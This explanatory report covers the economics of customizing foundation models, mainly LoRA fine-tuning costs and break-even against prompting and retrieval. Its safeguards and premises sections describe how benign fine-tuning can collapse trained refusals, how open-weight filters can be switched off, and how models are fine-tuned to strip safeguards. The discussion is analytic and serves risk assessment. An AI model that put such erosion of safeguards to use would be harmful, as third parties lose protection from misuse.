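# Economic incentives to customize foundation models, and the safety costs that fall on others

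## Customizing a foundation model, and the claim that it harms others

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the language models behind chatbots, that is trained on broad data and that its maker intends others to adapt to many tasks. Such a model can draft a letter or summarize a contract, but it wasn't trained on a particular company's files, and its default way of answering is rarely the one the company wants. Customization is whatever the company does to fix these problems. It can write better instructions (prompting), look up relevant documents and include them with the question (retrieval), or train the model further on its own examples (fine-tuning).

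Of these methods, only fine-tuning changes the model itself, and it can alter behaviour the firm didn't mean to change, including how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests. The firm benefits from a better tool, but if the tool has also become less safe, some of the harm may fall on people who had no part in the decision.

### One insurer, three methods

An insurer might want an assistant for its claims department. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), conducted by the European Union's insurance authority, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the results, reports that 38% of respondents used retrieval, 21% fine-tuned, and 27% did neither. For core work such as claims, insurers tend to build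 their own application on top of somebody else's model, called the base model.

Prompting is the easiest method to try. The insurer writes a page of instructions telling the model to read the claimant's account, list the relevant policy terms, answer in a set format, and refer anything about a serious injury to a staff member. It may add a few worked examples. All this text goes into the model's input with every request. The weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output, don't change, so deleting the text undoes the customization. Belcic and Stryker, in *RAG vs. fine-tuning vs. prompt engineering*, an explainer for IBM, rank prompting as the least demanding of the methods in time and resources. But the assistant has no access to the policy an adjuster is handling unless somebody pastes it in.

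Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates the pasting. When an adjuster asks whether a certain policy covers a burst pipe, software searches the insurer's documents for passages close in meaning to the question and adds the best matches to the model's input. The model then answers from the combined text. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes an adjuster with an unfamiliar claim who searches old claims for comparable injuries or causes of damage. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) presents a prototype for processing claims documents and describes retrieval over policy details and claim histories as a natural next step. RAG also leaves the underlying model unmodified, according to Red Hat's *RAG vs. fine-tuning*. When a policy changes, the insurer replaces a document, but it has to maintain the search system and the data behind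 it.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights or adds new ones. The insurer collects past claims, pairs each with the response a good adjuster gave, and trains the model until its outputs resemble those responses. It can update all of the model's weights, or keep them fixed and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Either way, the new weights are used to compute every answer the model gives, including answers to questions unrelated to insurance.

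In a real case close to this one, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a fairly small open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. Their paper, *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, used about two million vehicle-warranty claims from PCMI, a company that sells software to insurers and car makers. Given a customer's complaint and a mechanic's diagnosis, the model had to state the repair. On 200 checked cases, every answer from the fine-tuned model followed the required format, and human annotators judged that 81.5% matched the recorded repair, apart from minor omissions. With prompting alone, the base model followed the format 6.5% of the time. Only 29.5% of its answers were usable, and 64.4% of those were correct.

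The format figures somewhat overstate the benefit of fine-tuning, because this base model was unusually bad at following a template. Qwen-Instruct, another open-weight model of about the same size, kept to the format 86.5% of the time with prompting alone. If unusable answers count as wrong, the prompted base model got about 19% of the 200 cases right, prompted Qwen about 61%, and the fine-tuned model about 82%. A gain of about twenty points over prompted Qwen is still large enough to interest an insurer. The insurer could also combine methods, fine-tuning for format and trade vocabulary while retrieving the policy text for each claim.

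### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Safeguards are the trained behaviours, filters and monitoring that keep a model from doing harm. Some of them are in the model's weights. Before release, the organization that makes a model usually trains it to decline certain requests, such as those for working malware or a forged medical report. These refusals come from the same weights that produce claim summaries, so training the model on claim summaries can disrupt them.

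Other safeguards are software and people outside the model. One filter screens requests before they reach the model, another screens its answers, and the service's operator watches for abuse and can close accounts. Fine-tuning doesn't change these safeguards, but if the insurer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, it loses the original service's filters and monitoring and must build replacements or go without. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch them off, as Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

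| What the insurer does | Refusals trained into the weights | Filters and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts or adds retrieval on the model maker's service | Weights unchanged | Model maker's stay in place |
| Fine-tunes on the model maker's service | May weaken | Model maker's stay in place |
| Runs an unmodified open-weight model on its own servers | Weights unchanged | Only what the insurer sets up |
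| Fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers | May weaken | Only what the insurer sets up |

A model with unchanged weights can still behave unsafely, since a cleverly worded prompt can get past a refusal in any of these rows. But only in the last row are both kinds of safeguard in doubt at once, and a firm can have good reasons for choosing that arrangement. Mo and colleagues kept their model on the premises so that sensitive claim data would never leave the organization. Their main evaluation measured usability and accuracy, not whether the model still refused what it should.

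### The parties

The *provider* makes the base model. The *host* runs it, and is often the provider but can also be a cloud company or the insurer. The *customizing firm*, here the insurer, adapts the model and puts it to use. Its *users* are the people who type into the assistant. *Third parties* are everyone else the assistant's output can affect.

Real arrangements are more complicated. The PCMI base model came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built it on a Llama model from Meta. University researchers and a software supplier then fine-tuned it for a trade in which the supplier's customers include insurers. Any insurer that used such a tool would be downstream of two providers and a supplier, and the car owner would be downstream of the insurer. Casper and colleagues note that such supply chains, which are more common with open-weight models than with closed ones, make it harder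 to settle who is accountable for a harm.

The risk of harm depends a good deal on who the users are. An assistant that only adjusters can open will get few hostile requests, but anyone can type anything into a chatbot on the insurer's website. In DLA Piper's summary, 64% of the insurers' use cases were internal and 36% were customer-facing.

Third parties include a pedestrian who claims against a policyholder's motor insurance, or the target of a fraudulent email that a stranger got the insurer's website chatbot to write. Policyholders are hard to classify because they have a contract with the insurer but no say in how it trains its models, and they probably don't know that it trains them.

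Some harm to claimants has nothing to do with safeguards. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six recent models on 3,780 constructed claim files covering motor, property and health insurance. The models decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Human experts averaged about 97% on the pay-or-refuse decision in a sample of the files. When an assistant rejects a valid claim, the claimant suffers a loss. But that error can happen with any method of customization, so a case against fine-tuning has to rest on harm that fine-tuning adds. Fine-tuning may well make the error rarer, as it did with repairs in the PCMI case.

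### The argument in five premises

The claim that customization harms others is mostly about fine-tuning, particularly benign fine-tuning, in which a firm trains a model on ordinary task data without intending to weaken its safety.

1. Firms fine-tune when their own gain exceeds their own cost.
2. Cheaper training produces more fine-tuned models.
3. Fine-tuning often weakens safeguards.
4. Part of the resulting harm falls on people outside the transaction.
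5. Neither prices nor law charge that harm to those who could prevent it.

Firms therefore take too little care, meaning spending that lowers expected harm, such as testing a fine-tuned model and restoring its refusals of harmful requests. They may also fine-tune too much. Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on outsiders and is missing from the price the decision-maker pays.

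Some invented figures show why the second half of the conclusion includes a "perhaps". Suppose fine-tuning is worth $100,000 to the insurer and costs $20,000. Without testing, the model causes $12,000 of expected harm to strangers; a $5,000 round of testing and repair would cut that to $2,000. The insurer bears none of the harm, so it skips the testing and gains $80,000 instead of $75,000. When the harm to strangers is counted, testing would have been better by $5,000. The insurer therefore takes too little care, but the fine-tuning itself is still well worth doing. Now suppose a smaller insurer faces the same costs and expected harm, but fine-tuning is worth only $25,000 to it. It goes ahead for a private profit of $5,000, but it should not have fine-tuned at all, because the total is a loss of $7,000 without testing and $2,000 with it. How many firms resemble the second one is an empirical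 question that cannot be settled from the five premises alone.

Each premise could turn out false, and different evidence would tell against each.

The claim that firms fine-tune when their gains exceed their costs is close to a truism if "gain" covers anything a manager might want, including prestige. It is informative only if an outsider could measure those gains and costs. Evidence against it would include records of firms fine-tuning without ever checking whether a good prompt would have been enough, and firms routinely turning down profitable fine-tuning because of the danger to strangers.

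The claim that cheaper training leads to more models would fail if prices fell but the number of models in use stayed flat, or if the number rose for an unrelated reason, such as better open-weight models to start from. Computing may not be the expense that holds firms back. Belcic and Stryker list data preparation alongside training as a reason fine-tuning is demanding, and the PCMI project needed a five-stage cleaning process before its claims were fit to train on. If most of the budget goes on cleaning records, cheaper training changes little. The number of models in use is also hard to count, since Casper and colleagues warn that nobody can easily track how open-weight models spread or who uses them.

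Researchers report different results on whether fine-tuning often weakens safeguards. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, find that 100 benign examples can be enough for refusals to collapse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies to the same effect and adds that screening the training data for toxic content does not help, because the data contain none. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found comparatively modest damage from ordinary benign data in their setting. A broad set of tests in which refusals mostly survive fine-tuning on the kind of data firms really use would count against the premise that safeguards are often weakened. Guo and colleagues also report that a few safety examples can restore refusals, which bears on the cost of precautions but not on that premise. Casper and colleagues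 mention thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to remove safeguards, but these show only what fine-tuning can do, not what happens when a firm such as an insurer customizes a model without that aim.

Those same stripped models cast doubt on the premise that outsiders bear part of the harm. If a fraudster can download one in minutes, an insurer's weakened chatbot may add nothing to what the fraudster could already do. The premise would also fail if the insurer bore the damage itself, through lost business or botched claims it had to correct, or if most weakened assistants were available only to staff and nobody tried to misuse them.

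Of the premises, lawyers would contest the last, that nobody makes those who could prevent the harm pay for it. Evidence against it would include court awards against firms that released untested models, provider contracts that make customizing firms pay for damage, and liability insurers that raise premiums for firms that cannot show test results. The cost has to fall on somebody able to prevent the harm, so a judgment against a small insurer for a flaw that only the provider could have found would be weak evidence. The money also has to be collectable in practice. A right to damages is worth little to the target of a fraudulent email who cannot trace it to the chatbot that produced it.

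## What an adapter is and what training one costs

Cheaper training can lead to more fine-tuned models only if the price of training was holding firms back. For a job the size of the insurer's, one training run for an adapter, rather than the whole model, now costs about $13 on a small open-weight model and just under $1,000 on one of the largest. Adapters are usually made with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Hu, Shen and colleagues devised it at Microsoft (*LoRA*, 2021) because it was prohibitively expensive to keep a separate fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, for every task.

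### A small correction to a large matrix

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix W with d rows and k columns turns a list of k numbers, x, into a list of d numbers, Wx, which later parts of the model use. Full fine-tuning adjusts all dk entries of W. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two other matrices, A and B, to add a correction, so that the output becomes Wx + BAx.

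The correction is the product of two thin matrices. A has r rows and k columns, and it squeezes the k input numbers down to r. B has d rows and r columns, and it expands those r numbers back to d. BA therefore has the same shape as W, but everything it does has to pass through a bottleneck of r numbers, which limits the kinds of change it can make. The number r is the adapter's rank, and the firm picks it before training. Training then goes like this:

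1. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly like the base model.
2. Run some training examples through the model and measure how far its predictions are from the wanted answers.
3. Work out how each entry of A and B should move to make the wanted answers more likely, and move it a little way in that direction. The learning rate sets how far.
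4. Repeat for the rest of the data, usually in several passes, and save A and B as the adapter.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 16 trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a default rank of 16, with 8 for simple tasks and 32 to 64 for mathematics and code. It puts the point of diminishing returns at about 128.

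Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task requires only a low-rank change, since the model already has most of the abilities the task needs. They found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, where the full rank of a matrix was as high as 12,288. On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, the smaller model RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with 0.8 million trained parameters and 88.9 when all 355 million were trainable.

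### What an adapter saves

The biggest saving is in memory. For every weight it trains, the software must store a gradient, which records how the weight should change, and usually some running averages of past gradients. With an adapter, it doesn't need to store these for the fixed weights. On GPT-3, this cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, about the size of the model's weights.

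Adapters reduce storage even more. Using a rank of 4 and correcting only two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues produced a GPT-3 adapter of 35 megabytes, while a fully fine-tuned copy would have taken 350 gigabytes. A hundred customized versions would need 354 gigabytes in total, including the base model they share, instead of 35 terabytes.

A host can also run many adapters on one copy of the base model. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells LoRA training, explains that a single server can hold many adapters in memory and answer requests for different ones in the same batch. The host can instead add BA into W before deploying the model, which removes any delay from the extra multiplication but makes it awkward to share the model among customers.

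LoRA saves much less computation, because every training token still has to pass through the whole model. Thinking Machines counts the multiplications for a square matrix with N rows. Full fine-tuning needs N² to compute the output, N² to carry the error signal back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how the matrix should change. LoRA avoids only the last of these and adds 6Nr for the adapter. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA needs about 33.9 million multiplications per token instead of 50.3 million. The firm therefore trains 0.78% as many numbers but still does 67% of the arithmetic. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the result, gives the same 67% for LoRA in general.

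*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced memory use further by compressing the fixed weights. Models commonly store each weight in 16 bits. QLoRA uses 4, which allows only 16 distinct values, and spaces those values to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights tend to follow. The software expands the weights back to 16 bits for each calculation, and the adapter stays at 16 bits. Fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights had required more than 780 gigabytes of memory on GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. QLoRA reduced this to less than 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional GPU, and the team trained its best chatbot on one such GPU in 24 hours.

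Shrinking the adapter saves little more space. In the team's breakdown for a model with 7 billion weights, the compressed base model took up 5,048 megabytes and the adapter took up 26 megabytes.

### When an adapter matches full fine-tuning

Training an adapter is a poor way to save money if it produces a noticeably worse model. Whether it does depends partly on which of the model's weights the adapter corrects. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which relate the words of a text to one another. Dettmers and colleagues couldn't match full fine-tuning that way on a large model, and succeeded only after they put adapters on every layer. Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters did worse than adapters in the other main layers, which hold most of a model's weights, even when both had about the same number of trained weights (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion).

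The dataset also has to fit the adapter. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Its report gives a rough estimate of about 2 bits of capacity per trained number and about 1 bit of information per token (a word or piece of a word, around four characters on average). By the report's parameter counts, a rank-16 adapter on every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B would have about 44 million trained numbers and so hold perhaps 88 million bits. Ten thousand insurance claims of 1,000 tokens each contain about 10 million bits, which would fit easily. The two million warranty claims that Mo and colleagues used would contain 200 million bits even at 100 tokens each, and might need a higher rank. The estimate is conservative because it assumes the adapter memorizes the data, and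 learning the general pattern should take less capacity.

Thinking Machines has an interest in the conclusion that LoRA is good enough, but other work mostly supports it. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) reports no detectable difference between adapting 0.26% of an image model's weights and updating all of them. The comparison used only three training runs per method and had wide error margins, so it could have missed a modest difference. It did correct an earlier reading, based on single runs, that LoRA matches full updating only on larger models.

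*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a less favourable result for LoRA, comparing it with full fine-tuning on sorting prompts into safe and unsafe. With learning rates chosen in advance and 15 runs per method, full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. But the preset rates were four times too high for both methods. Compared with its best rate, LoRA lost 3.4 points, which is more than the gap between the methods, while full fine-tuning lost 0.2.

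Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate was consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and that it changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that the best rate depends more strongly on rank in one common configuration, falling as the rank rises. The two results are compatible, since Thinking Machines divides the correction by its rank and that configuration doesn't. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) advises firms with limited computing budgets to tune the learning rate first, and to tune it again after moving to a higher rank.

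For the insurer, then, an adapter probably sacrifices little or no quality, but it should budget for several training runs rather than one.

### The price of a run

Thinking Machines sells LoRA training on open-weight models through a service called Tinker. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists prices per million training tokens, counting each token once per pass through the data. If the insurer has 10,000 past claims of 1,000 tokens each and makes three passes, it pays for 30 million tokens. The table compares Tinker's prices in November 2026 with those of Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. The Bedrock prices come from the August version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*.

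| Service | Base model | Per million training tokens | Run of 30 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Qwen3-8B | $0.44 | $13 |
| Tinker | Qwen3.5-397B (64K context) | $6.60 | $198 |
| Tinker | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $32.00 | $960 |
| Bedrock | Llama 2 13B | $1.49 | $45 |
| Bedrock | Llama 2 70B | $7.99 | $240 |

Bedrock looks like worse value than the table suggests because the Llama 2 models are several generations old. For $240, Bedrock provides a much weaker base model than Tinker does for $198.

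Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Thinking Machines prices these by the weights in use, so an adapter for a larger model can cost less to train than one for a smaller model. GPT-OSS-120B has 117 billion weights but uses 5 billion for each token, so the insurer's run would cost about $22. The same run would cost about $123 on Qwen3.8-27B, which is less than a quarter of the size but uses all its weights for every token. Training on long documents also costs more. On Qwen3.5-397B, raising the maximum example length from 64,000 to 256,000 tokens increases the price of the run from $198 to $360.

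Training prices can rise as well as fall. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, notes that the price of training Qwen3-8B rose from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens in July. Huynh, writing for the cloud vendor Beam, also estimates that raw GPU time is two to four times cheaper for small models, which would save the insurer at most $10 on a $13 run.

These sums are still small by the standards of a few years ago. In June, *Pricing Update* (AliciaFrame, 2024) announced on Microsoft's blog that the company would charge for fine-tuning by the token instead of by the hour. At the new rates, fine-tuning on 30 million tokens would have cost $240 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $2,400 for GPT-4, and a firm can now fine-tune far more capable models for less.

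### What the training bill leaves out

Preparing good examples usually costs more than training on them. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* advises firms to start with 50 well-made examples and work up to hundreds or thousands, and warns that a large set of unpruned internal data can make the model perform worse than expected. Dettmers and colleagues likewise got a better chatbot from 9,000 good examples than from 450,000 from a different dataset. The insurer already has its adjusters' past answers, but somebody must remove personal details, throw out mistaken decisions and put the rest in a consistent form. If that takes an adjuster two minutes per claim at $40 an hour, preparing 10,000 claims costs about $13,300, compared with $13 for the training run. Even on Kimi K3.1 Pro, preparation costs more than the run if each claim takes longer than about nine seconds.

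The insurer also needs an engineer to set up the training and compare the results, and people to judge whether the answers are good. Bedrock's human evaluation tool costs $0.21 per completed task, but the customer must also supply and pay the workers. Checking that the model still refuses harmful requests is a separate expense, covered in a later section.

Customers also pay to run the model after training it. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, charges for training a fine-tuned OpenAI model, for using it, and for every hour it is available, even if nobody uses it. Microsoft deletes a deployment after 15 days without requests, though the customer keeps the model. Without a long-term commitment, AWS charges $23.50 an hour for each unit of capacity that serves a customized Llama 2 model. Running one unit continuously for 30 days costs $16,920, compared with $45 or $240 for the training run.

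AWS charges less for models that customers train elsewhere and import. A model the size of Llama 3.1 8B needs two units at $0.05718 a minute each, or about $6.86 an hour, and AWS stops billing when requests stop. Two hours at that rate still cost more than training Qwen3-8B.

Not every provider charges by the hour. Google Cloud bills a tuned Gemini model by the token, according to *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. It charges the base model's price on its global service and, for newer models, 1.5 times that price in specific regions. Such pricing is probably possible partly because a provider can serve many adapters from one base model. For a firm with only occasional requests, the difference between paying by the hour and paying by the token can easily exceed the cost of training.

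An adapter only works with the base model it was trained on, because BA corrects one particular W. When a host retires that model, the firm must either move the model and adapter to another host or train a new adapter on a newer model. A host may retire a model within months of adding it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on December 12, 2025 that Tinker had added two Qwen3-VL models, which handle images as well as text. Thinking Machines retired both on June 12, 2026, along with 17 others. OpenAI's decision to end its fine-tuning service, covered later, leaves customers with fewer options, since they can't download the base model and run it themselves. The insurer can reuse its claims data for a new adapter, but it has to repeat the tuning and evaluation.

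A hypothetical first-year budget compares these costs. It assumes that Qwen3-8B needs the same two units of AWS capacity as Llama 3.1 8B, that adjusters use the assistant eight hours a day on 22 days a month, and that an engineer costs $100 an hour.

| Item | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Five runs at different learning rates | $66 |
| Data | Two minutes on each of 10,000 claims | $13,300 |
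| Engineering | Two weeks | $8,000 |
| Evaluation | Two adjusters each check 200 answers, at five minutes per answer | $1,300 |
| Hosting | 2,112 hours at $6.86 | $14,500 |
| One retraining | Five more runs, a week of engineering, evaluation again | $5,400 |

The total is about $42,600, of which $132 goes on training compute, including the retraining. The wages are guesses, but training would still be a small share of the total if they were halved or doubled. If Tinker made training free, this insurer would save 0.3% of its budget, so further price cuts are unlikely to persuade many firms in its position to fine-tune. Earlier savings may have mattered more, particularly when QLoRA let firms fine-tune on a single GPU instead of a rack of expensive hardware. Cheaper labelling, or hosting without an hourly charge, would now attract more new firms than cheaper training would.

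Compute can still be the largest cost for firms with a lot of data or unusually demanding training. Training on two million claims of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes over the data, uses 6 billion tokens, which would cost $2,640 on Qwen3-8B but $192,000 on Kimi K3.1 Pro. AWS charges $80 an hour for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model generates its own answers and learns from their scores, so a two-day job costs $3,840. This method can also reduce labelling costs, because the firm supplies sample prompts and a scoring rule instead of thousands of finished answers.

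## When fine-tuning pays better than prompting or retrieval

The insurer pays for data preparation, engineering and evaluation before its fine-tuned model handles any claims. It recovers that money only if each request then costs less, or each answer is worth more, than it would with prompting or retrieval. If F is the up-front cost and s is the saving per request, fine-tuning breaks even after N = F/s requests.

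### How many requests it takes

Suppose the insurer already has an assistant that works well enough. It runs on Inkling, a large open-weight model made by Thinking Machines. Each request contains 3,000 tokens of instructions, examples and claim text, and produces a 300-token answer. Thinking Machines charges $1.87 per million input tokens and $4.68 per million output tokens for Inkling on Tinker, so a request costs about $0.0070. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B might do the same job with 500 input tokens, because it was trained on examples that taught it the instructions. At $0.195 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, each request would cost about $0.0003.

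The saving is about $0.0067 per request. If F is $50,000, a round figure that allows for more work than the budget above, the insurer breaks even after about 7.4 million requests.

That calculation assumes Inkling processes the whole prompt from scratch for each request. Hosts can cache text that opens every request, meaning they store its processed form and charge less to reuse it. If 2,500 of the 3,000 input tokens are always the same, Tinker charges $0.374 per million for those tokens. The Inkling request then costs $0.0033, and break-even moves to about 17 million requests. Caching weakens the case for fine-tuning because it lowers the price of the same text that fine-tuning would have removed.

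The insurer might also have had a cheaper option than paying full price for Inkling. The table shows how many requests the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B must handle to recover $50,000 when compared with each alternative.

| What the insurer would use instead | Cost per request | Saving per request | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | $0.0070 | $0.0067 | 7.4 million |
| Inkling, 2,500 tokens cached | $0.0033 | $0.0030 | 17 million |
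| Inkling on Tinker's serverless service, still in beta | $0.0042 | $0.0039 | 13 million |
| The same, 2,500 tokens cached | $0.0021 | $0.0019 | 27 million |
| Inkling 2 Small, a newer model | $0.0012 | $0.0009 | 54 million |
| Inkling 2 Small, 2,500 tokens cached | $0.0005 | $0.0002 | 202 million |

The fine-tuned model costs the same in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from the cost of the alternative. A firm that fine-tuned when Inkling was the best available choice would have lost most of its saving once Inkling 2 Small came out, if the newer model could do the job.

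None of these volumes is realistic for the insurer. At 10,000 claims a year and ten requests per claim, it would need 74 years to reach even 7.4 million requests. A very large company can get there much sooner. *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026), by AT&T's chief data and AI officer, reports that the company processes an average of 45 billion tokens a day. At 3,300 tokens per request, that is about 13.6 million requests a day. Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy* reports that the company has roughly 150 AI applications. An average one would therefore reach 7.4 million requests in about 12 weeks.

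### Shorter prompts, smaller models and better answers

The insurer in the example both shortened the prompt and moved to a much smaller model. If it fine-tuned Inkling instead and cut the prompt to 500 tokens, a request would cost $0.0023, a saving of $0.0047. If it sent the long prompt to an unmodified Qwen3-8B, a request would cost $0.0008, a saving of $0.0062. That is 93% of the saving from both changes, without any fine-tuning.

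How much of the saving comes from fine-tuning therefore depends on how well the small model performs before training. If an unmodified Qwen3-8B can do the job, fine-tuning saves only another $0.0005 per request and breaks even after about 103 million requests. If it can't, the firm needs fine-tuning to switch to the small model, so the whole $0.0067 saving is due to fine-tuning. In the warranty-claims project, one prompted model got about three times as many cases right as another of similar size. Trying a few small models with a careful prompt takes days, so firms have little reason to skip it.

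A firm of the insurer's size should fine-tune only to get better answers, because accuracy can easily matter more than token costs. If a wrong answer costs the insurer $1 of an adjuster's time, one percentage point of accuracy is worth $0.01 per request, which is more than the token saving. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that is one point less accurate than Inkling therefore loses money however many requests it handles. But a fine-tuned model that is 20 points more accurate than the alternative, as in the warranty project, saves $0.20 per request and breaks even after 250,000 requests, even if tokens cost the same. If a wrong answer costs $5, the model breaks even after 50,000 requests, or six months at the insurer's volume.

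### When the fixed cost comes back

The insurer may have to pay F more than once. If the host retires the base model after a year, the insurer has to break even within that year, which takes about 20,000 requests a day. This could happen with Qwen3-8B, the model in the example. Thinking Machines still offers it but retired Qwen3-8B-Base, the version without chat training, in June 2026, and later marked three other models for retirement on October 23.

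The second F should be much smaller. The insurer needs about 800,000 requests to recover the $5,400 retraining cost estimated above. If it moves the old model to another host instead, the alternatives will keep improving as that model ages.

The insurer also pays for hosting by the hour, and the AWS capacity in the earlier budget cost $14,500 a year. Even if it saved the full $0.0070 that each Inkling request would have cost, the insurer would need about 2.1 million requests a year to cover hosting, before recovering any of F.

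Firms that buy their own hardware face a similar calculation. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) compared nine open-weight models with six commercial services in 54 scenarios. The hardware for models with fewer than 30 billion weights often paid for itself within three months. The largest models took longest and made sense only for organizations with heavy, sustained use. These results apply whether or not the firm has fine-tuned the model.

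### What each method does well

Prompting is best when the task is still changing. If the insurer decides that staff must review all injury claims, it can change the prompt the same day. A fine-tuned model might need new examples, another training run and another evaluation. A prompt also transfers to a new base model with little work.

Retrieval suits facts that the model can't know or that change often. *TILES* (2026) tested frontier models on business tasks with and without relevant company context. Retrieval raised accuracy by 28.9 points on average, but the gain depended on what information the model lacked. On tasks whose answers couldn't have been in the training data, models scored about 23% without retrieval and gained 64.3 points with it. On tasks based on public information, they gained 18.1 points. On control tasks, where models already had the information they needed and scored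 about 96%, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. *TILES* didn't compare retrieval with fine-tuning, but its control results suggest that retrieval won't fix problems caused by something other than missing information.

Retrieval can also enforce access rights, because the software can check which files an employee may open before it adds anything to the model's input. A fine-tuned model uses the same weights for everyone, so if it has memorized a confidential settlement, no setting reliably hides that settlement from only the users who shouldn't see it. Deleting a document from a search index is also far easier than removing its influence from trained weights.

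Retrieval and fine-tuning also have different costs. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) lists the size of the document database and the cost of each search among the factors in retrieval's price per request. For fine-tuning, it lists the number of training examples and the price of training on them. The firm can spread this training cost over every request it later handles.

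Fine-tuning is most useful for consistent behaviour, fixed formats and narrow skills that are easier to demonstrate than to describe. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) trained IBM's small Granite models to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous queries. Granite-4.0-micro's F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missed suggestions, rose from 56.8% with prompting alone to 89.7% with a LoRA adapter. The adapted model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger OpenAI model that the team only prompted. GPT-5.6 Sol's suggestions were about as precise, but it missed more of the plausible meanings.

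The advantage was smaller when the models had to respond before seeing any retrieved documents. The adapted Granite models scored about 85%, close to the prompted large ones. Their main benefit was in the part of the retrieval system that decides whether to ask for clarification, because the prompted models tended to ask about queries that were already clear.

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, has combined fine-tuning with retrieval. It and another company, Engram, trained a 27-billion-weight Qwen model on about 100 million tokens of synthetic client matters, which stood in for a law firm's accumulated files. Some of that knowledge went into the weights and some into structured notes. Harvey reports that the trained model searched more selectively and used 58% fewer tokens on the tasks it completed. The model still searched, so the result supports using fine-tuning to improve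 retrieval rather than replace it.

### Firms that fine-tune and firms that only change models

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax research, retrained all the weights of Qwen3.5-397B to produce a model called Thomson. In their paper *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues ran both models on the same prompts, with the same tools wherever a test allowed them. Thomson averaged 78.5 over 24 benchmarks, compared with 73.0 for the base model.

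Just over half of that gain comes from two benchmarks. Political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3, and performance on long inputs from 53.0 to 75.3. The other 22 benchmarks gained just under 3 points on average. Legal tasks, the main target, improved from 73.3 to 78.4, while coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9 and factuality from 76.2 to 73.7.

Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that training a model on the company's own material, with help from human experts, produces gains that giving a model access to that material doesn't. The benchmarks only partly support this. Thomson beat its base model by 5.6 points on processing and retrieving from documents, but by only 1.6 points on long legal research tasks, where a model can look things up.

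The final training run cost less than $450,000, but Chen and colleagues put total development at about $40 million, including staff, experts and experiments. Thomson Reuters would need about 6 billion requests to recover that at $0.0067 per request. That volume is more plausible given that the first feature to use Thomson can run 100 questions on each of 10,000 documents, producing a million answers in a single large job.

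Harvey also fine-tunes, but with an adapter. Its Tenet model is Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, plus a rank-64 adapter that Harvey trained on about 150 GPUs for two months. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, that would cost roughly $1.1 million, far more than a $13 run. Harvey reports that Tenet completes almost twice as many held-out tasks as the base model on Harvey's own legal benchmark, a rise of 9 percentage points. The base model must therefore have completed only about one task in ten. On a related contracts benchmark, the rise was 2 points, or one task in a 50-task test.

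Harvey's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June as customers used its AI agents more. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that the margin turned positive after Harvey released Tenet and made other changes to how it uses AI. Nobody has published how much of the recovery came from fine-tuning. For document review, Harvey fine-tuned a different open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and reports better answers than the strongest alternatives at about a tenth of the cost. As in the Qwen3-8B example, some of that saving presumably comes from starting with a cheaper model.

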